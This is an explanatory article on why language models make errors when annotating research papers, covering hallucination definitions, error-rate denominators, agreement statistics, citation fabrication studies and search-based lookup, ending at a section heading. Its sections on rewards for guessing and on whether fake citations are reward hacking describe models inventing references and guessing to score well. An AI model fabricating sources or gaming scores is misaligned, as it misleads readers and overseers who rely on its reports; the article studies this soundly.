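# Why language models make different errors on facts and on judgements when they annotate research papers

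## Factual and evaluative claims in a note on a paper

An annotation of a research paper is a structured note made of separate statements about what earlier work the paper cites, what numbers it contains, where its code is, whether it is new and whether it matters. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now write many of these notes. They get some of the statements wrong, and not always in the same way. A reader can find a miscopied accuracy figure by checking the paper, but can't look up whether the paper is important.

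Language models have an obvious use in literature reviews, where someone has to sort through thousands of papers and extract the same few details from each one worth keeping. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. Seven language models scored above 0.90 in balanced accuracy on all three of its screening tasks. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of relevant papers a model keeps and the share of irrelevant ones it rejects, so a model can't score well by rejecting everything.) *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found that most of the leading models it tested extracted data from articles well, though they could struggle with scientific context and nuance.

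Research databases need similar notes in large numbers. *Measuring research data reuse in scholarly publications using generative artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model trained to read an article and fill in a fixed record of whether the authors generated new data, whether they reused existing data, and the citations, web addresses and identifiers that support each answer.

Notes written for peer review contain more opinion. Over half of the roughly 1,600 researchers surveyed by the publisher Frontiers had used AI for peer review, up from 24% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The share was 32% in IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025). These figures depend heavily on who answers (Frontiers found 77% in China and 31% in North America), but the practice is common even by the low ones.

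### Six claims about one paper

Take an invented paper whose authors test a way of answering questions about hospital records. A model's annotation of it contains six claims:

1. The dataset comes from Okafor and Lind (2024).
2. Accuracy was 71.4% on 1,200 test items.
3. The code is at a given address on GitHub, a website where researchers post code.
4. The method is a retrieval method, meaning that it searches a collection for relevant passages before it answers.
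5. The paper is the first to test this on clinical text.
6. It is an important advance.

Claim 1 is wrong if the work it names does not exist, in which case the reference is fabricated, or if the paper's data came from somewhere else. A reader can check whether the work exists in a library catalogue and where the data came from in the paper's methods section.

Claim 2 is wrong if the results table has a different number. It is also wrong if 71.4% is in the table but belongs to another model or test set. That mistake is easier to miss, because a hurried checker who searches for "71.4" will find the number. A checker can test claim 3 by opening the address, which may be dead or lead to an unrelated project. A dead address may still have worked when the model wrote the note. All three claims are factual because a record, or the paper itself, can show whether they are true.

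Claim 4 depends on a category scheme, although it looks like one more of these. Suppose the authors also fine-tuned their model, meaning they trained it further, on hospital records. One scheme would file the paper under retrieval and another under fine-tuning. Once somebody has written the scheme down, claim 4 is either right or wrong. Until then, two careful readers can disagree about it without either misreading the paper.

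A single earlier paper that ran the same test on clinical text would disprove claim 5. Confirming the claim is harder, since a search that finds no such paper may have missed one. Someone also has to judge what counts as the same test. If another group tried a similar method on X-ray reports, for example, were the authors still first? Claim 5 is therefore a mixed claim, an evaluative claim with a checkable part.

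Claim 6 is purely evaluative because it is about how new, important or good the work is, and no record contains the answer. A critic can show at most that, say, four of five specialists who read the paper thought it minor.

Researchers who study peer review sort statements along similar lines. In *Argument Mining for Understanding Peer Reviews*, Hua, Nikolov and colleagues (2019) split 400 reviews into 10,386 statements and labelled each as an evaluation, a request, a fact, a reference or a quotation. In *Peerispect*, Ghorbanpour, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) observe that reviewers mix subjective remarks with checkable ones. Their system extracts the checkable claims, finds the relevant passages in the manuscript and tests whether those passages support the claim.

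Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice, though. The instructions in *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for fact-checking reviews, separate comments that the paper under review does not support ("factual") from comments that are wrong about importance, scope or novelty ("judgment"). They put a mistake about a *cited* paper under "judgment", but by the definition above it would be factual, because anyone can check the cited paper. *ReviewMap* (2026) has a single category, assessment, for comments on whether the evidence supports a specific claim and comments on whether the paper meets the standards of its field. A checker can do much of the work of verifying the first kind with only the paper, but needs to know the field to verify the second. So a count of "factual errors" from one project may not cover the same mistakes as a count from another.

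### What counts as a hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for a model's false statements, but researchers have used it for two different failures, contradicting a source text and contradicting the facts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who work on summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but those who work on general question answering would not, because it is true.

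A statement in a note on a paper can also be false even though the source supports it, or true without that support. Suppose the invented paper gives its accuracy as 71.4% because of a typing error, and the real figure was 74.1%. A model that copies 71.4% is faithful to its source but writes something false. Now suppose the model adds that Okafor and Lind collected their records in two hospitals, which is true but appears nowhere in the paper. Both statements are hallucinations under the broad definition, which covers any statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the source it relies on.

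Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly. They propose that evaluators specify in advance the source of truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict, then mark each claim true, false or unknown. Only false claims count as hallucinations. The choice of definition matters a good deal in practice. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve passages of law and then answer questions from them. For one system, working on the EU's data protection law, 5.6% of claims were hallucinations when the count included unsupported claims, but only 1.5% contradicted the evidence.

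(The literature also has the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and they are a trap. Liu and colleagues give the standard meaning of an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source cannot confirm, which may well be true. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses it for output inconsistent with the training data or with reality.)

Even with the source of truth fixed, a yes-or-no label doesn't record how serious an error is or whether a literally true statement is misleading. Reiter's September 2025 blog post, *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives examples of both from work on generated text. In a summary of a medical consultation, falsely stating that the patient was vomiting is a serious error, while falsely stating that the patient's wife was vomiting is a much smaller one. In a basketball report, a sentence about the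 Grizzlies is followed by one saying that a player "added" 15 points, implying that the player was on that team. The player did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue as a hallucination, whether or not it is literally true.

That standard is demanding, but it seems the right one for notes on papers. "Accuracy was 71.4%" is literally true but quite misleading if an older method scored 73% in the same table. Reiter's borderline cases are also relevant to these notes. Readers disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" has two players or three, and so about whether a sentence on it was false. Claim 4 raises the same problem. Even the number of hallucinations in a text can be unclear, since it depends on how the checker divides up the text.

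### Counting errors: what goes under the line

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims checked. Published rates often use a different denominator, which can change the result severalfold for the same output.

Suppose a model annotates ten papers, and each note has three factual fields: the data source, the accuracy and the code address. Of the 30 fields, the model leaves 10 blank, gets 17 right and gets 3 wrong, with each error in a different note.

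| What the count is divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (the claims checked) | 3 / 20 | 15% |
| Questions asked | 3 / 30 | 10% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 3 / 13 | 23% |
| Notes, counting each note with at least one error | 3 / 10 | 30% |

If all three errors had been in the same note, the last figure would drop to 10% and the others would not change. Someone could also easily make the model look better by adding the 30 unchecked statements (claims 4 to 6 in each note) to the 20 answers, which would give 3 errors in 50, or 6%.

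Every row of the table has a counterpart in real work. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers per question asked, and separately reports wrong answers per question answered. The first rate is the second multiplied by coverage, the share of questions the model answers. In the example, coverage is two thirds, so 15% of questions answered is 10% of questions asked.

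*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 factual questions that they answer from memory. To measure how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know, the paper reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get fully right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5's rate means that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining 61% of questions, or about half of all the questions, not that four in five of its answers were false. Those models are now old, but the measure is still in use, and a model that knows more still doesn't necessarily guess less. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest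 hallucination rate, at 4%.

Counting hallucinations per claim and per answer can rank two systems in opposite orders. On data protection questions, Das and colleagues found hallucinations in 2.9% of the claims from a system built on GPT-4 and in 3.4% of those from a system built on Mixtral, a smaller open model. But the GPT-4 system wrote longer answers, with about 13.5 claims each against 10.1, and 30.9% of its answers contained at least one hallucination, against 20.1% for Mixtral. Which system is better depends on whether someone uses single claims or whole answers. The per-claim rate suits a database that stores each field separately, while the per-answer rate should matter more to a person who reads the whole note and acts on it.

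None of these rates counts omissions, which are things in the paper that the annotation should have recorded but did not. If the model leaves out the code address, it has made no claim, so there is nothing to mark wrong. A model that answered only the eight of the 30 questions it was surest of, and got them all right, would have a hallucination rate of zero but leave 22 fields empty. *HalluHard* (2026) makes the same point about tests that check claims one at a time, where accuracy alone can rise simply because a model commits to less. Evaluations therefore usually also report recall, the share of the information that should be in the annotation that is actually there.

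Omissions need their own count, and medical researchers have been fairly good about keeping one. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn babies leaving intensive care, separates omissions from unsupported assertions and from contradictions of the chart. The omission rate can be higher than the hallucination rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of model-written clinical notes, which covered 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *Trial Files*, which covers model-written summaries of clinical trials, marks a field "NA" when the summary lacks it. That is reasonable for counting hallucinations, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of completeness.

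### Measuring agreement when there is no record

Claim 6 can't be included in any of these calculations because there is no record to check it against. For claims like this, and for category labels like claim 4, researchers ask several people to judge the same papers and measure how often they agree.

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two experts each read 100 papers and say whether each one is an important advance:

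| | Expert B: important | Expert B: not important | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: important | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Expert A: not important | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The experts agree on 92 of the 100 papers, but on only two of the ten that at least one of them called important.

Cohen's kappa is meant to catch this. It compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own habits but paid no attention to the other's choices:

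kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here each expert says "important" 6% of the time. By chance, both would say "important" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the papers and "not important" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, so e = 0.887. Their actual agreement, 92%, is only slightly higher. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each had called half the papers important and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

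Many statisticians regard this drop as a defect and call it the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1 keeps the same formula but calculates chance agreement as e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "important" labels. With two labels, e is at most 0.5, and it shrinks as one label becomes rare. For the table above, e is 0.113 and AC1 is 0.91.

So the same hundred pairs of judgements yield 0.29 or 0.91. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, ran into this problem when annotating papers. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, and on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, their agreement was 0.84, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), who include Gwet, also prefer AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating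 inter-rater reliability*, based on psychiatric diagnoses.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, give a good reason to be cautious about AC1: it can be positive even when raters label at random, provided they use the labels in similarly lopsided proportions. Two experts who each called a random 6% of papers important would be expected to agree about 89% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.87 and a kappa of zero. Menzner and Leidner treat the coefficients as answers to different questions and want researchers to choose one before seeing the results. If the purpose is to find the few important papers, kappa's low score is accurate. In the trial study, one evaluator never used the "community" label, so a kappa near zero was perhaps less of a paradox than it looked. It is safest to print the whole table.

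Categories are not always easier to agree on than judgements. Zec and colleagues' evaluators had an observed agreement of 0.39 on what type of main outcome a trial had, and 0.87 on whether the trial was of good or poor quality. They had a published scoring scale for quality, which probably helped.

Raters can agree strongly and still be wrong, as Menzner and Leidner note, and their disagreements may reflect real differences of interpretation. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), rating tasks often have several "correct" answers, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that not everyone accepts the thresholds behind the usual verbal grades for kappa, which run from "poor" to "almost perfect".

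A model's errors on facts are hard to compare with its errors of judgement, mainly because a false fact contradicts a record whoever checks it, whereas a poor judgement shows up only as disagreement with people who also disagree with one another. Suppose a model labels all 100 papers in the table "not important" without reading any of them. It agrees with expert A on 94 papers, while expert B agrees with expert A on 92. The model's AC1 with expert A is 0.94, also higher than the AC1 between the two experts, but its kappa with expert A is zero.

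## Citing from memory

A language model without search can't look up references, so it writes them the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely.

Suppose a model has seen only the title and abstract of the invented paper on hospital records, and someone asks it where the dataset came from. After "The dataset comes from", a surname is likely, especially one that is common in writing about hospital records. Once the model has written "Okafor", some coauthors become more probable than others. The names and the topic then narrow down the title, and the title narrows down the journal and the year. If the training text contained this reference hundreds of times, the model will strongly favour the right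 continuation at each step, and the reference will be correct. If the training text contained it once or never, some continuations will still be more probable than others, and the model will write a complete reference to a paper that may not exist, because nothing in the process checks the reference against a record.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical fabricated citation as a mixture of real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues. References follow rigid templates that models imitate easily, so a reader can't identify the fake ones by appearance.

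### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training would produce such errors even if the training text contained none. The first part of the argument is about pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through further training, called post-training.

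The argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements in the sorting test come from the training distribution and are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

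err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of the sorting test the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text.

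The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half sorting test. Suppose 10% of the possible errors are above the threshold. Each has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes, but only 5% of the test. The sorter can also misplace valid statements below the threshold. If those statements make up 10% of real text, a calibrated model must write something from below the threshold 10% of the time. Nearly all of that must be errors, because there are few valid statements below the threshold and each has a tiny probability.

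If a model sorts 10% of statements wrongly, there is one valid statement for every 500 errors, and δ is 0.01, the model will write errors at least 18.8% of the time (0.20 − 0.002 − 0.01 = 0.188).

How badly a model sorts correct statements from incorrect ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelled word it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and Kalai and colleagues call facts like these arbitrary. Most bibliographic details are also arbitrary, since a paper's topic doesn't determine who its third author was.

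For arbitrary facts, the theory gives a bound that depends on how many of them appear only once in the training text. The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20 out of 100 references are to papers that appear only once among them, Turing's estimate is that the next reference has about a 20% chance of being to a paper that hasn't appeared yet. Similarly, if a base model matches this distribution, about 20% of the references it produces must be ones absent from its training text. The model cannot distinguish the real unseen references from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the real, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

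The exact version is about questions and answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If a model trains on 100 million examples that each answer a question such as "Which paper introduced this dataset?", and 20 million of the questions appear only once, then sr is 0.20. With at least 1,000 possible wrong answers per question, the second term is 0.002. The third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If δ is 0.03, the model will answer wrongly at least 15.3% of the time. With only a million examples and the same proportions, the third term rises to 0.118 and the lower bound on the error rate falls to about 5%.

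The bound applies when each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it, and when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations in practice, where texts contain mistakes and people state the same fact in many ways. People also have to ask each question about as often as it comes up in training, so a researcher who mostly asks about obscure papers should expect a worse result.

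Calibration is the condition that matters most. Pretraining tends to produce it, because a miscalibrated model, one with a large δ, could improve its training score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to a common claim. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

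The bound also requires a set of valid answers, so it applies to claim 1, about where a dataset came from, but not to claim 6, that the paper is an important advance.

### Evidence for the bound, and its assumptions

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is half the slope one might expect, but miscalibration also increased, and the bound subtracts it.

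Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when fewer facts appeared only once. The theory implies that damaging a model's calibration could reduce hallucination, and it did. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Late repetition made two other models worse, but early repetition cut their hallucinations by 8 to 10%. All four models are tiny by current standards, so the direction of the main effect is more reliable than its size.

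This bound builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is whatever the distribution of documents supports. *Innovation* (2026) questions this definition, pointing out that a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. A reference to a real paper that Wikipedia never mentions would count as fabricated. The 2025 version avoids this problem by starting with statements already divided into valid ones and errors.

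The earlier framework also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for science, where known patterns make some unseen statements more plausible than others. The researchers trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, and found that a larger share of facts seen only once in training led to more correct discoveries. Going beyond the training text is apparently useful when a model proposes a chemical formula, but it's much less useful for references. A cardiologist's publication record makes some titles more plausible than others, but it can't show which of them exist.

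### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain after post-training to the way models are tested. Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way.

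Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting a tenth of them right. If only correct answers count, the guessing model scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it also gives 36 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, each error costs 3 points. The guessing model now scores 64 − 108 = −44, and the cautious one still has 60. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

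Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a real example in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. When the questions stated how errors would be scored, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

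*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this explanation. It argues that "rewarded for guessing" misdescribes the cause, because a model can only generate text and so doesn't choose between answering and withholding an answer. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also text, and training can make it more or less likely. Some models now produce it often. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests for a reference.

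It is harder to establish whether rewards cause models to invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares base models with post-trained versions of the same models on 900 questions about law, medicine and other sciences. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. The table gives the share of answers with at least one citation that was fabricated or did not support the claim.

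| | Plain question | Question asking for at least two citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The figures for base models are low because these models rarely cite anything. One base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, against 76% for its final version. The jump in the second row is the important result. Longer answers alone do not explain it, since a prompt that asked for length without mentioning sources led to less fabrication.

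Naboulsi had preregistered a more specific prediction, that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure sources, but the increase was about as steep for well-known ones. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure, is possible but unproven, because models that simply followed the request for citations would produce the same pattern. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. The study did show how a careless reward could do harm. A scoring model trained only on the surface features of citations scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, and the feature it rewarded was the number of citations.

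### How often models invent references

In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Three much larger studies from 2026 are more relevant now, though they count different things: one by Topaz and colleagues, one by Xu and colleagues, and Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

| Study | Models | Subjects | What counts as fabricated | Range across models |
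|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | Ten biomedical fields | Responses whose title is in none of four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 40 fields of computer science | References whose title closely matches no known work | 14.2% to 94.9% |
| Naser | 10 | Four academic fields | References scoring below 80 out of 100 on a match of title, authors and year | 11.4% to 56.8% |

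Naser's threshold is the strictest, and many of the references that fall below it are real but garbled. Of the references counted as hallucinated, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references in that band, it found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the hallucinated references bore no resemblance to any indexed publication. With the threshold at 65, the range of hallucination rates falls to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The lower rates are probably more useful to a reader who wants to find the paper, and the higher ones to someone running a database that has to store correct details.

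Topaz and colleagues handled this problem better by scoring whether a paper exists separately from whether its details are right. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They had already identified 50 of the removed references as fabricated, and the other 19 were real. They asked each model, without web search, to supply the complete reference, including an identifier such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication). They counted a reference as "verifiable" if its title matched a real paper and an identifier led to that paper.

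Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated and 30.9% were verifiable. Another 12.0% had a real title but no working identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue but the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to answer.

Even the five models released in 2026, the newest of them in May, fabricated 35.3% of their responses, and only 31.8% of their responses were correct in every field. The average over all 26 models, some of them small and old, is a poor guide to any particular one. The worst, Ministral 3B, is very small.

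Even when the paper was real, the author list was often wrong. Among verifiable references, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the authors were correct in just 51.7%. Typically the model gave the right first author and invented the others. Two models that were equally good at naming real papers could differ enormously on this point:

| Model | Verifiable references, share of responses | Correct authors, share of verifiable references | Correct in every field, share of responses |
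|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

The theory of once-seen facts may explain these errors, although Topaz and colleagues did not test this. Other papers often refer to a work by its first author alone, as in "Okafor et al.", so that name appears in the training text far more often than the coauthors' names. The errors are easy to miss because someone who searches for the title will find a real paper, see the expected first author and probably stop there.

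These figures don't measure whether the cited paper supports the passage, so a model could get every field right and still cite the wrong study.

The ranking of models depends on whether declined requests are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate per request, at 10.2%, but it declined just over half of the requests and fabricated 21.3% of the answers it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined almost no requests and fabricated 13.0% of its responses, so it invented more references per request but fewer per answer. If Claude Opus 4.8 had declined every request for which it invented a reference, the 21.3% would have been zero, so its refusals seem only loosely related to what it doesn't know. They are still useful in a note on a paper, because readers can see from a blank field, but not from an invented reference, that they need to look up the source.

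### What changes the rate

Language models' references are more often invalid when they carry a recent publication date. Xu and colleagues asked each model for batches of references in 40 fields and extracted 331,809, about half of which were invalid. Some runs allowed online search, which made no consistent difference. The invalid share rose steadily with the publication year, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025.

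The last part of that rise is unsurprising, since the models came out between December 2024 and September 2025 and could have seen few papers from 2025. Their training data included plenty of papers from the 2010s, but newer papers have had less time to collect citations and discussion, so the training text mentions them less often. This is a problem for anyone annotating new research, because a note on a new paper most needs to cite recent work, which models recall least reliably.

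Asking for recent work can raise the rate of hallucinated references. Naser requested "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. Models hallucinated 74.1% of the recent references and 55.0% of the seminal ones, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones. Both rates are well above the 42% for the whole audit, which included other prompts, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

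The rate also varies by field. In Naser's audit it was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that AI researchers post their papers freely online, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, which appear less in training text. Differences can be just as large within a single discipline. Xu and colleagues found average rates of 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries, both branches of computer science. The most accurate model overall, from DeepSeek, had a rate of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous topics. A single figure for a model's reliability is therefore of little use to someone working in one field.

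Newer models are not always better. The error rate Naser measured fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Topaz and colleagues also found that, for every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references.

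The wording of the request also affects whether models give citations. When Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. An annotation template with a compulsory "source" field requests a citation, and the model will supply one whether or not it has a source. Allowing the field to be left blank helps. In Naboulsi's experiment, models gave a citation in 67.7% of their answers to the plain questions, but in 31.9% when the prompt added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing.

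### Repetition as a sign of fabrication

Repeating a prompt is a good way to check whether a reference is real. Naser ran each prompt three times. References that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in two or three. Xu and colleagues also found that real references were more stable over repeated runs. On their measure of stability, the best model averages were 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones. The references that recurred most often were to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing images.

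When a model writes a reference to a paper whose details appear many times in its training text, it assigns most of the probability to one continuation. If it has nothing definite to reproduce, it spreads the probability over many titles that are about equally plausible, so each run is likely to pick a different one.

Suppose that each time someone asks a model about a well-known paper, it has an 80% chance of giving the same real title. It will then give that title at least twice in three runs about 90% of the time. For another question, suppose the model picks at random from 50 invented titles. The chance that any title appears at least twice in three runs is 1 − (49/50 × 48/50), or about 6%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a repeated title is real about 94% of the time.

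Topaz and colleagues also saw this instability. Fifty of their passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, but the models hardly ever reproduced it and made up a new one instead.

Agreement between different models works in a similar way. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those from two models and 95.6% of those from three or more. Asking a model whether a reference is real seems to be much less reliable. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references to check, half of them invalid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The references may have been unusually hard, since researchers and reviewers had already missed the invalid ones in published papers.

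A filter that kept only repeated references would discard some real ones, since over a quarter of the references that appeared only once were real. These are likely to include the less famous papers that a specialist would most want to find. In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues found the same trade-off when they had each of four leading models answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did the number of correct answers, so a developer who adopted the check would see their model rank lower on any leaderboard that counts only accuracy.

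The check also needs some randomness, because a model will usually repeat the same invented reference word for word if the software always picks the most likely token. It would also have to compare author lists as well as titles to catch invented coauthors on a real paper.

Finally, repetition can't reveal an error that the model has learned as fact. Xu and colleagues found one reference with a wrong title in 16 published papers. A model trained on those papers could give the wrong title every time, and so could several models trained on the same text.

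## Looking up references and code links

A model with a search tool can look for a record of a paper instead of recalling the details. Search can catch errors that repetition misses, such as a wrong title that the model learned from its training text. But looking up a paper takes several steps, and each can fail in a different way.

Suppose the authors of the invented paper write that they used "the hospital records released by Okafor and Lind". To produce claim 1, a model has to:

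1. write a query, which may be too vague to find the paper
2. choose a result, which may be another paper by the same authors or a different version of the right one
3. copy the authors, title, year and other details, perhaps filling a gap from memory if the page doesn't show everything
4. attach the reference to a statement, which the source may not support.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested the first three steps on 104 computer science papers, describing each one loosely, as a researcher might in a draft ("Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked for each paper in three ways: searching the web; searching DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and writing out the reference itself; and searching DBLP and having software copy the record straight into a file.

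| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Paper not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Details or coauthors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

Searching DBLP nearly always turned up a paper, and letting software copy the record eliminated missing and wrong details. Neither change did much to prevent matches to the wrong paper, because a description such as "Chaki ieee25" can fit several. The only remedy is to ask the user which one they meant, which the experiment didn't allow.

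When the model used web search, its errors were plausible. It changed an author's name from "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", and it made up page numbers when it couldn't find them. The results in the last column are a little inflated, though, because Szeider also took the correct answers from DBLP, so a copied record was bound to match whenever the model had chosen the right paper.

A subtler problem is that a model can mix up two versions of a paper. Researchers often post a preprint online before a journal or conference publishes the paper. Suppose Okafor and Lind posted a preprint in 2023 and published the paper in 2024 with added records from a second hospital. A reference to either version is fine, but one that combines the preprint's year with the journal's page numbers matches neither. A model could also read the preprint and cite the journal article for a patient count that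 appears only in the preprint.

### How accurate the details are

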